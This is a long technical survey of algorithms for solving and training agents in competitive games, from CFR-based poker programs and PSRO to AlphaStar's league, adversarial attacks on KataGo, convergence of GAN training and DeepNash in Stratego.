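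Poker researchers measure results per hand in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750, and professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the average strategy had an exploitability of 2.2 in the abstract game. CFR converged much faster than its bound suggests. After 200 million iterations, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, and the exploitability was already below 13.

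These figures assume an opponent who also plays the abstract game. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced a faster way to compute a best response, which made it possible to measure exploitability in the full game for the first time. The table below, from *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), compares the exploitability of several programs with their losses to Cepheus, a nearly perfect player. The University of Alberta made the Hyperborean programs with variants of CFR and entered them in the annual computer poker competition.

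| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

Hyperborean 2009 did better against Cepheus than its predecessor did, but a best response could win 65% more from it than from its predecessor. Its designers had solved a more detailed abstraction in separate pieces, which improved its match results but gave no guarantee about exploitability. A program's result against a near-perfect opponent is therefore a poor guide to how much a worst-case opponent could win from it.

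### Cepheus

In 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced Cepheus, a program that solved the full game of heads-up limit hold'em without abstraction. The game has $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ information sets, or $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ after removing symmetries. Ordinary CFR would have needed 262 terabytes of storage, which compression reduced to less than 11. Cepheus used CFR+, a variant that updates the whole game tree in every iteration and resets negative regrets to zero, so an action that has done badly for a long time can return as soon as it proves useful. The computation took 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

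The final strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 milli-big-blinds (mbb, thousandths of a big blind) per hand, below the threshold of 1 that Bowling and colleagues had chosen for calling the game "essentially solved". At that threshold, a perfect opponent who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands, would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind, because the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. The calculation also showed that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb per hand. Visitors to a website later played 3.56 million hands against Cepheus and lost an average of 169.9 mbb per hand.

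CFR's guarantee covers the average strategy, but Cepheus plays the last one. The researchers also computed an average, found that it was more exploitable, and discarded it. They had seen the exploitability of the current strategy fall regularly towards zero in experiments, without a proof that it must. (DeepNash, a later program for the board game Stratego, uses a method designed to make the current policy converge.)

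### DeepStack and Libratus

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any number of their chips, which raises the number of decision points in the two-player game to more than $10^{160}$. Storing a full strategy is impossible, so the next programs returned to search, adapted to handle hidden cards.

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that uses CFR to compute a new strategy each time it has to act. The program tracks how likely it would be to hold each hand given its own past play, and how much the opponent could expect to earn with each hand. These two lists are enough to solve the rest of the game without making the overall strategy more exploitable. Instead of searching to the end of the game, the program looks a few moves ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what every possible hand is worth at that point. The network was trained on millions of randomly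 generated situations that CFR had solved.

In late 2016, 33 professionals played 44,852 hands of poker against DeepStack, which won by an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or 486 ± 40 after a statistical correction for luck. Only 11 of the professionals finished the 3,000 hands requested. DeepStack beat ten of those 11 by a statistically significant margin. Its lead over the other was 70 ± 119, which could have been due to chance.

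Nobody can compute DeepStack's exact exploitability. Moravčík and colleagues proved that it would be small if the network's errors were small and CFR ran for long enough, but the proof does not apply to the version that played, which considered only a few bet sizes to save time. They also tested DeepStack against a "local best response", an opponent that is given the program's probabilities for each action and picks its own best action on the assumption that nobody will bet again. This opponent won more than 3 big blinds per hand from each of three competition programs that relied on abstraction, four times what they would have lost by always folding, but lost at least 0.35 big blinds per hand to DeepStack. The test gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so a better opponent might still find a weakness.

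Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus played the same game in January 2017. It first solved an abstraction to obtain a "blueprint" for the whole game, using a form of CFR that samples parts of the tree. Late in a hand, it built a more detailed abstraction of the remaining game and solved that in real time (Brown and Sandholm, *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*). Libratus beat four leading specialists over 120,000 hands by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, at 99.98% statistical significance (The Gradient, *Libratus*). Brown and Sandholm call it the first program to defeat top professionals at this game (*Libratus*, 2017), although DeepStack's matches came earlier. DeepStack's opponents were professionals recruited through national poker federations, whereas Libratus faced specialists in the two-player game. Its exploitability in the full game is also unknown.

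### Pluribus

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, plays six-player no-limit hold'em. They computed its baseline strategy, called the blueprint, by self-play with sampled CFR in eight days on one 64-core server, at an estimated cost of $144. During a hand, Pluribus searches a few moves ahead and assumes that each player can then continue with the blueprint or with one of three variants that fold, call or raise more often. Opponents in the search can therefore switch strategies to punish predictable play, such as always choosing rock in rock–paper–scissors. Before acting, Pluribus also computes what it would do with every hand it could hold, so that it balances bluffs against bets with strong hands.

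In the main experiment, 13 professionals took turns in groups of five against one copy of Pluribus. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand after a correction for luck, with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm report a one-sided p-value of 0.028, but a two-sided 95% interval would run from about −1 to 97, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. In a second experiment, two more professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

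Cepheus's exploitability limits what any opponent can expect to win from it, but Pluribus has no such limit. With six players, even an exact equilibrium strategy would not provide one, because the other players may not be following the same equilibrium, as in the driving game.

CFR still keeps every player's regret low in a six-player game, so the joint play in training approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. But averaging each player's strategy separately loses the correlation between them, and the averages may not form any kind of equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong human players, and the evidence for Pluribus's strength comes from 20,000 hands against 15 professionals.

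## Cycles, populations of opponents and hidden weaknesses, 2003–2026

CFR has to work through every decision in a game, or in an abstraction of it. That is impossible in Go or in a complex video game, so developers train a neural network against some opponents and hope that it also does well against the rest. The simplest choice of opponent is the latest copy of the network, but training can then cycle endlessly, as in rock–paper–scissors.

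### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be what player $v$ wins from player $w$. In a transitive game, every player has a rating $f$ and $\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w)$. In a cyclic game, each player's results average to zero over all opponents, so wins against some players come with losses to others. To split a game, each player's average result is used as its rating, and the cyclic part is what remains after subtracting the differences in rating from $\phi$.

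Suppose A beats B by 4 points on average, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. If each player is also counted as tying with itself, the average margins are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. Used as ratings, these averages imply that A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 2. Subtracting these predicted margins from the actual ones leaves 3 points for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, the same cycle as in rock–paper–scissors. If the ratings were the same but this cyclic part were 1 point instead of 3, A would beat both B and C, and B would beat C, so a game can have a cyclic part even when no players beat each other in a cycle.

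Balduzzi and colleagues also give a purely cyclic example, the disc game, in which each player is a point in a disc and $\phi(v,w) = v_1w_2 - v_2w_1$. The centre ties with every player, so it is an equilibrium strategy. A learner at $v$ that plays a copy of itself improves fastest by moving in the direction $(v_2, -v_1)$, at right angles to the line from the centre. After a step of size $\eta$, the learner beats its previous version by $\eta\lVert v\rVert^2$, but its distance from the centre grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a learner that beats its previous version 100 times in a row ends up 64% further from the equilibrium, provided it has not yet reached the edge.

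How much cycles matter depends on the skill level at which they occur. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that games people enjoy have a common shape. Skill is the vertical axis, and the width at each height represents the number of cycles among players of that skill. The shape is widest in the middle because there are few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone, but many ways to be mediocre. The researchers found this pattern in nine games.

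They also proved that very long cycles exist. If two players can use their early moves to tell each other which strategy they are following, they can win or lose on purpose to match any table of results. Noughts and crosses allows 47 strategies with any pattern of wins and losses among them, and Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Nobody would play these strategies to win, but human games support the broader claim. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) analyses a billion online games and finds the most cycles at middling ratings, where most of the players are. *JiangJun* (2023) finds a similar pattern in more than 10,000 games of Chinese chess.

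Czarnecki and colleagues use this shape to explain why training against many opponents helps. They sort strategies into layers, so that everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one and all cycles stay within a layer. A learner that only has to beat its latest opponent can cycle within one layer forever. If the layer consists of rock, paper and scissors, a learner that has to beat all three at once must find a strategy from a higher layer. The number of opponents needed depends on the width of the layer, so the middle of the game, where layers are widest, is the hardest part to get past.

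### The double oracle method

A training program also needs a way to find useful opponents. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, wanted to plan a robot's route past hidden sensors. Listing every route was impractical, but finding the best route against a known mixture of sensor positions was easy. Their double oracle method needs only such best responses. It starts with one strategy per player and repeats these steps:

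1. Solve the small game in which each player may use only the strategies collected so far.
2. Find each player's best response, from the full game, to the other's solution.
3. Add these responses to the collections, and stop if neither is new.

The top left corner of the following game is the earlier example with value 1/7. The entries are the row player's payoffs, and the four marked "any" can be any numbers.

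| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | any | any |
| **Row 4** | 2 | −1 | any | any |

Suppose the method starts with row 1 and column 1. The row player's best response to column 1 is row 1, which earns 3, so the value of the game is at most 3. The column player's best response to row 1 is column 2, which holds the row player to −1, so the value is at least −1. The method adds column 2, which the column player now prefers. The row player's best response to column 2 is row 2, which earns 1, so the value is at most 1.

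With row 2 added, the small game has the solution found earlier, with probabilities 3/7 and 4/7 for the rows and 2/7 and 5/7 for the columns. Against the column player's mixture, row 3 earns 0 and row 4 earns −1/7, both less than the small game's value of 1/7. Against the row player's mixture, columns 3 and 4 give the row player 2/7 and 4/7, both more than 1/7. Neither player has a better response, so this is an equilibrium of the full game. The duality gap, which is the difference between the limits, fell from 4 to 2 to 0, and the method never used the four unspecified entries.

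The method always finishes in a finite game, because in the worst case it collects every strategy, though it is then slower than solving the whole game directly. In the robot problem it needed far fewer strategies. On the smallest map, with 32 sensor placements, it took 15 rounds and 1.9 seconds, while linear programming took 56.8 seconds. On a larger map it took 18.3 seconds and linear programming took almost two and a half hours, although the linear program was short of memory there.

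### Learned best responses

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies the same loop to games in which nobody can compute an exact best response. The method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts with a policy that plays at random. In each round it fixes a mixture of the opponent's existing policies and uses reinforcement learning to train a new neural network against that mixture. It then plays the new policy against the old ones to estimate the missing payoffs, and uses the enlarged payoff table to choose the next mixture.

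Several familiar methods differ only in how they choose the mixture. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives a form of self-play, weighting every past policy equally gives a form of fictitious play, and using the equilibrium of the payoff table gives the double oracle method. Balduzzi and colleagues compared these choices in Colonel Blotto, a game from Borel's notes of 1921 in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields. The uniform and equilibrium mixtures performed about equally well, and both did far better than self-play. A variant that trained each policy only against opponents it already beat or tied did better still, because it encouraged the policies to specialise.

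Each round of PSRO requires a complete training run for every new policy, and the payoff table also grows. Two players with 100 policies each have 10,000 pairings, so playing 1,000 games per pairing takes ten million games. With six players, ten policies each make a million combinations. Researchers are still trying to reduce this computation, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove the simulated games. The stopping rule is also weaker, since a training run that finds no better response may have missed one that exists.

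### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build economies and armies in real time and see only part of the map. Each player chooses one of three races, which have different units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained the system. The networks first learned from 971,000 recorded games to imitate human players. They then improved by reinforcement learning in a league of current and past agents, with a KL penalty for moving away from the human-like policy.

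The league had three kinds of agent:

- Three main agents, one per race, had to do well against everyone.
- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. After beating all of them in more than 70% of games, or running out of time, an exploiter saved a copy in the league and started again from the human-like policy.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

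Only the main agents were meant to be strong all-round players. They spent 35% of their games on ordinary self-play and 50% against past members of the league, and the rest mainly against exploiters and old opponents that they could no longer beat. To avoid wasting games on easy opponents, the league chose past member $B$ for agent $A$ with probability proportional to

$$\big(1 - P(A \text{ beats } B)\big)^p,$$

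where a larger $p$ concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. If $p = 2$ and $A$ beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. Fictitious play would divide the games equally and could overlook a rare strategy that beats $A$ every time.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. Main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824, which gave the main agents about a 76% chance of beating those trained without exploiters. The league as a whole also became harder to exploit. Elo ratings alone can mislead, as a separate comparison without exploiters showed. Pure self-play reached 1519, close to the 1540 reached by mixing self-play with games against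 past opponents. But its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

The full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Those of one race formed about three million rock–paper–scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. The final agents played online against people who did not know whom they were facing, and ranked above 99.8% of active human players with each of the three races. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games did not measure how well someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

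OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, against a simpler mixture of opponents. It played about 80% of its training games against its current version and the rest against past versions. It defeated a professional team and won 99.4% of its online games against the public, but some human players found ways to exploit it.

### Adversaries against KataGo

Go offers a clearer test of hidden weaknesses, because the best programs are much stronger than any human. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents solely to beat KataGo.

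The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. In ordinary self-play, the search uses the program's own network to predict the opponent's moves, but the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Since an untrained network would lose every game to KataGo and learn little, the adversary began against an early, weak version and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. It could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights.

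The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. Wang and colleagues blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing was safe, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

A second adversary, trained against the protected version of KataGo, exploits a deeper flaw. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until just before the capture. KataGo lost 97.3% of games to this adversary when running 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

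One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players used the same idea against several other Go programs.

Yet the adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, and KataGo beats amateurs. This cycle puts all three in the same layer of Czarnecki and colleagues' scheme, despite the enormous difference in strength between KataGo and an amateur. A superhuman player can therefore be part of a cycle, even if cycles become rarer as players improve.

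If both sides play Go perfectly and take each colour equally often, each wins half the time, so the value of the game is 0.5. An opponent won 97.3% of its games against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.473, out of a maximum of 0.5. By this measure, KataGo was almost as exploitable as a player who loses every game, although it could beat any human who did not know the trick.

### Do search and further training remove the weakness?

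One reply is that KataGo's developers had never trained it for such positions, and that more search or training would fix the problem. In December 2022 they began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with these rings. A later version, using only 32 simulations per move, won all 50 test games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary began winning again with a slightly different ring.

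Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025). They attacked newer versions of KataGo and ran their own contest, in which an adversary and a defender took turns improving for nine rounds. The table combines results from both teams.

| Version of KataGo | Adversary | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
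| 2022, no defence | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | From the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | New | 4,096 | 4% |

Both measures help. The new adversary's win rate against the nine-round defender fell from 81% to 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. But search alone is expensive: ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, and the undefended program still lost most of its games. Training on known attacks also gives uneven protection. The May 2024 version had more than twice as much of this training as the May 2023 version, yet a retrained adversary beat it more often, even though it searched 16 times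 as much as in the earlier test at 4,096 simulations. (The adversaries differed too, so the rise does not prove that KataGo became weaker.)

An adversary's win rate below 50% does not show that KataGo is exploitable in the formal sense, because perfect play wins half the time. But an adversary that wins 42% of its games does show a serious blind spot if it is otherwise a weak player, because KataGo should win nearly every game against such an opponent.

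The new adversary that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the computation spent on the nine-round defender. Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations per move, well above the 64 needed for superhuman play.

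Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program reached professional strength but still lost to ring attacks, so the convolutional network was not the only cause. They suspect that self-play contributes, because a program that plays only copies of itself rarely faces an opponent that knows how to attack a ring the program has misjudged.

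A more varied population might expose such mistakes, and Wang and colleagues suggest PSRO or a league like AlphaStar's. The nine-round contest was a small step in that direction, with one exploiter and a defender that had to counter each new attack. The defender learned to beat almost every attack it had seen, but it lost again to small changes in the shape of the ring, which human players handle easily.

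## Making the current policy converge, 2014–2023

AlphaStar's league kept training from cycling by varying the opponents. Another approach is to change the learning rule so that two learners converge on their own. The guarantees for fictitious play, multiplicative weights and CFR concern the average strategy. Keeping that average takes one extra running total per action in a game small enough to store in a table, but it is much harder with neural networks.

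### The cost of an average

One way to play the average policy is to save every version of the network and pick one at random before each game. A network with 100 million weights takes about 400 megabytes, so 10,000 versions need 4 terabytes. Another way is to train a second network to imitate the average, but this adds errors and needs a long record of past play. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) point out in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that one such method, neural fictitious self-play, kept two data sets that were 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game.

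Averaging the networks' weights takes little compute, but it produces a different policy from averaging their action probabilities. Suppose a policy has a single weight $w$ and chooses heads with probability $\sigma(w)$. A version with $w = 10$ nearly always chooses heads, and one with $w = -4$ does so 2% of the time, so the average policy chooses heads 51% of the time. The average weight is 3, which gives heads 95% of the time.

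Averaged weights can still work well when the versions are similar. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online strategy game with hidden information. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A moving average of its weights, in which older versions gradually fade out, was consistently stronger than the latest version. The theorems about average strategies do not explain this experimental finding.

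### Generative adversarial networks

The problem became pressing with a method for generating images. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. They compare the two to counterfeiters and police. The game is

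$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

If $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_G(x)$ are the probabilities of an image among the real and the generated ones, the best response for the discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x)} .$$

The optimal discriminator outputs 0.75 for an image that is three times as common among real images as among generated ones. Against this discriminator, the generator does best when its images have the same distribution as the data. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every image, and the value of the game is $-\log 4$.

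Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this equilibrium if the discriminator plays a best response at every step and the generator's distribution is updated directly in small steps. In practice, training updates the networks' weights, and the discriminator usually gets only one or a few steps for each generator step. The payoff is then no longer convex in the generator's weights or concave in the discriminator's, so the usual conditions for convergence do not hold, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

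In practice, these networks were notoriously unstable. A simple case shows one reason. Suppose the data are numbers with mean $v$ and the generator produces numbers with mean $\theta$. In a later variant, the Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator gives each number a score, and its payoff is the average score of the real numbers minus that of the generated ones. If the score is $y$ times the number, the payoff is $y(v - \theta)$. Let $x = v - \theta$ be the generator's error. The generator then chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$, and the discriminator chooses $y$ to maximise it. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$.

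### Why gradient play circles

If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, the new position is

$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x .$$

Squaring and adding makes the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005. After 100 steps the players are 1.64 times as far away as when they started. This is the same outward spiral as in the disc game.

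Averaging does not make this version converge, because the spiral grows faster than the average can shrink it. If the players take turns instead, so that $y$ responds to the new value of $x$, the quantity $x^2 - \eta xy + y^2$ never changes. The players then circle the equilibrium at a nearly constant distance, and their average converges to it. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) proved in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that this contrast holds for unconstrained games of this kind in any number of dimensions.

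Smaller steps do not stop the cycling. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of no-regret methods that includes multiplicative weights, in the limit of infinitely small steps. It proves that in any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, the path from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often.

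For multiplicative weights, the main step of the proof is short. Let $u(x,y)$ be the row player's expected payoff and $(x^*, y^*)$ an equilibrium that uses every action. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(x^* \| x)$ changes at the rate $u(x,y) - u(x^*,y)$, which is what the row player earns minus what the equilibrium strategy would have earned. For the column player the rate is $u(x,y^*) - u(x,y)$. The sum is

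$$u(x,y^*) - u(x^*,y) = v^* - v^* = 0,$$

because an opponent who uses every action in equilibrium must be indifferent among them, so each equilibrium strategy earns exactly the value of the game against everything. The total divergence from equilibrium therefore never changes, and learners that start away from the equilibrium stay away. The rest of the proof shows that the motion also preserves volume in a suitable set of coordinates. By a theorem of Henri Poincaré, bounded motion that preserves volume must keep returning.

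If some actions are not used in any equilibrium, the learners gradually abandon them and then cycle among the rest. They are guaranteed to converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no randomising. Even while they cycle, their average regret falls as $1/t$, faster than the usual $1/\sqrt t$, so low regret does not show whether the current strategy is good.

### Looking ahead

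One remedy is for each player to respond to where the opponent is about to be. In the extragradient method, which G. M. Korpelevich published in 1976, both players first take a trial step:

$$\hat x = x - \eta y, \qquad \hat y = y + \eta x .$$

They then go back to where they were and take the real step, using the gradients from the trial position:

$$x' = x - \eta \hat y = (1-\eta^2)x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta \hat x = (1-\eta^2)y + \eta x .$$

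The cross terms cancel again, which leaves

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = \big[(1-\eta^2)^2 + \eta^2\big](x^2+y^2) = (1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4)(x^2+y^2).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ the bracket is 0.9901, so each step multiplies the distance by about 0.995. After 100 steps the distance is 0.61 times its original value, so the spiral now leads inwards.

The trial step doubles the number of gradients to compute. Optimistic methods, which go back to a 1980 algorithm by L. D. Popov, avoid this by predicting the next gradient from the last two. If $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ for the player who minimises, the update is

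$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 2\eta g_t + \eta g_{t-1},$$

and the other player does the same with the signs reversed. The update assumes that the gradient will change again by as much as it has just changed. In the $xy$ game it also brings the players about 0.5% closer at each step. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, proved that the last iterate of this method converges in every unconstrained game with payoff $x^\top A y$. *Interaction Matters* (2018) showed that convergence is exponentially fast when $A$ is square and invertible.

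Neither method alters the payoffs, so both approach an equilibrium of the original game. The guarantee has to be weaker if it covers every game with a smooth payoff that is convex in one player's choice and concave in the other's. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (2022) proves that in all such games the last iterate's gap falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$ for both methods, with or without limits on the strategies, and that this rate matches a known lower bound. The average of the iterates achieves $1/T$. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes at most 100 steps for the average and at most 10,000 for the last iterate.

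The choice of method matters more for the last iterate than for the average. An optimistic version of multiplicative weights has an excellent guarantee for its average, and its last iterate also converges, but at a speed that depends on the game. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) reviews a proof that this convergence can be arbitrarily slow even in zero-sum games. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, attribute the slowness to the method's memory. It adds up all past payoffs, so a long record in favour of one action takes a long time to outweigh. The optimistic gradient method starts each step from the current strategy and does not have this problem.

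*Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) extends convergence to some games that are not convex-concave, but no one has shown that training a real image generator is such a game, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental. Gidel and colleagues trained generators on a standard set of small images and measured the inception score, which rewards images that are recognisable and varied. With their larger network, a standard optimiser scored 7.51 and the version with a trial step scored 7.90. Averaging that version's weights still helped, raising the score to 8.47.

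### Adding a penalty and moving the reference

The other remedy changes the game. Suppose that both players in the $xy$ game pay a penalty for leaving a reference point, here $x = 1$, $y = 0$. The payoff becomes

$$xy + \frac{\beta}{2}(x-1)^2 - \frac{\beta}{2}y^2 ,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$ this game has a single equilibrium at $x = y = 0.5$, and ordinary simultaneous steps of size 0.1 bring the players about 9% closer to it each time. They converge quickly, but to the wrong place. With $\beta = 0.1$ the equilibrium is only 0.1 away from the original one, but each step covers just 0.5% of the remaining distance.

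Solving the game with the strong penalty and a fixed reference point gives the regularised equilibrium. Repeatedly making the solution the new reference point and solving again leads back to the original equilibrium. The second solution is $x = 0$, $y = 0.5$. Each round multiplies the distance from the original equilibrium by 0.71, and after ten rounds it is 0.03.

Perolat and colleagues worked this out for games with hidden information, with a KL penalty instead of squared distance. If player 1 uses the policy $\pi^1$ and picks action $a^1$, and player 2 uses $\pi^2$ and picks $a^2$, player 1's reward becomes

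$$r(a^1,a^2) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^1(a^1)}{\pi^1_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^1)} + \beta \log\frac{\pi^2(a^2)}{\pi^2_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^2)} .$$

The expected value of the first logarithm is player 1's KL divergence from the reference policy. The second logarithm adds player 2's penalty to player 1's reward, which keeps the game zero-sum. With the penalty, the total divergence from equilibrium, which stayed constant in the calculation above, falls at a rate of at least $\beta$ times its current size, so it shrinks exponentially. This divergence is measured from the regularised equilibrium, which depends on $\beta$ and the reference policy.

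They also proved that repeatedly replacing the reference with the latest solution leads to an equilibrium of the original game. With each replacement, the divergence from the original game's equilibrium falls by at least the divergence between the new solution and the old one. It can stop falling only when the solution stops changing. The solution then equals its own reference, so the penalty is zero and the solution is an equilibrium of the original game. The proof assumes that the players solve each regularised game exactly.

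### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and then tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. Each player has about $10^{66}$ starting arrangements, compared with about $10^3$ pairs of private cards in Texas hold'em. The game tree has about $10^{535}$ nodes, compared with $10^{360}$ for Go. These sizes ruled out both CFR tables and the kind of search that DeepStack used.

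Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program called DeepNash with the moving-reference method, which they call regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD). It repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards with a KL penalty towards the reference policy.
2. Let both players learn in the changed game until they settle.
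3. Make the result the new reference policy.

They illustrate it with matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. At the only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. The example starts with $\beta = 0.2$ and a reference policy that nearly always shows heads. The first solution below comes from their paper, and the later ones follow from the same equations.

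| | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference at the start | 0.999 | 0.999 | 2.00 |
| First solution | 0.90 | 0.26 | 1.27 |
| Second | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Third | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Fourth | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

DeepNash replaces each exact step with an approximation. A neural network learns from scratch, without human games, by playing both sides. It trains on the changed rewards for a fixed number of steps, even if it has not converged, and then moves smoothly to the new reference. The network gave every action some probability and so occasionally made absurd moves. To fix this, the researchers trained it further with small probabilities cut off, and filtered out remaining mistakes during play.

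In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, which placed it third among all rated players. With so few games, its true win rate against these opponents could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs. Most of its few losses to one of these, Celsius1.1, came when that program took the risk of capturing pieces early with a high-ranking piece. Even an exact equilibrium strategy would have some losses like these, because it guarantees only an average result.

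DeepNash learned to bluff and to hide the ranks of its pieces. In one game it chased a strong piece with a weak scout, as if the scout were its highest-ranking piece. The human opponent tried to trap the scout and lost a valuable spy. In another game DeepNash had lost two strong pieces but had identified the ranks of most of its opponent's best ones. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won.

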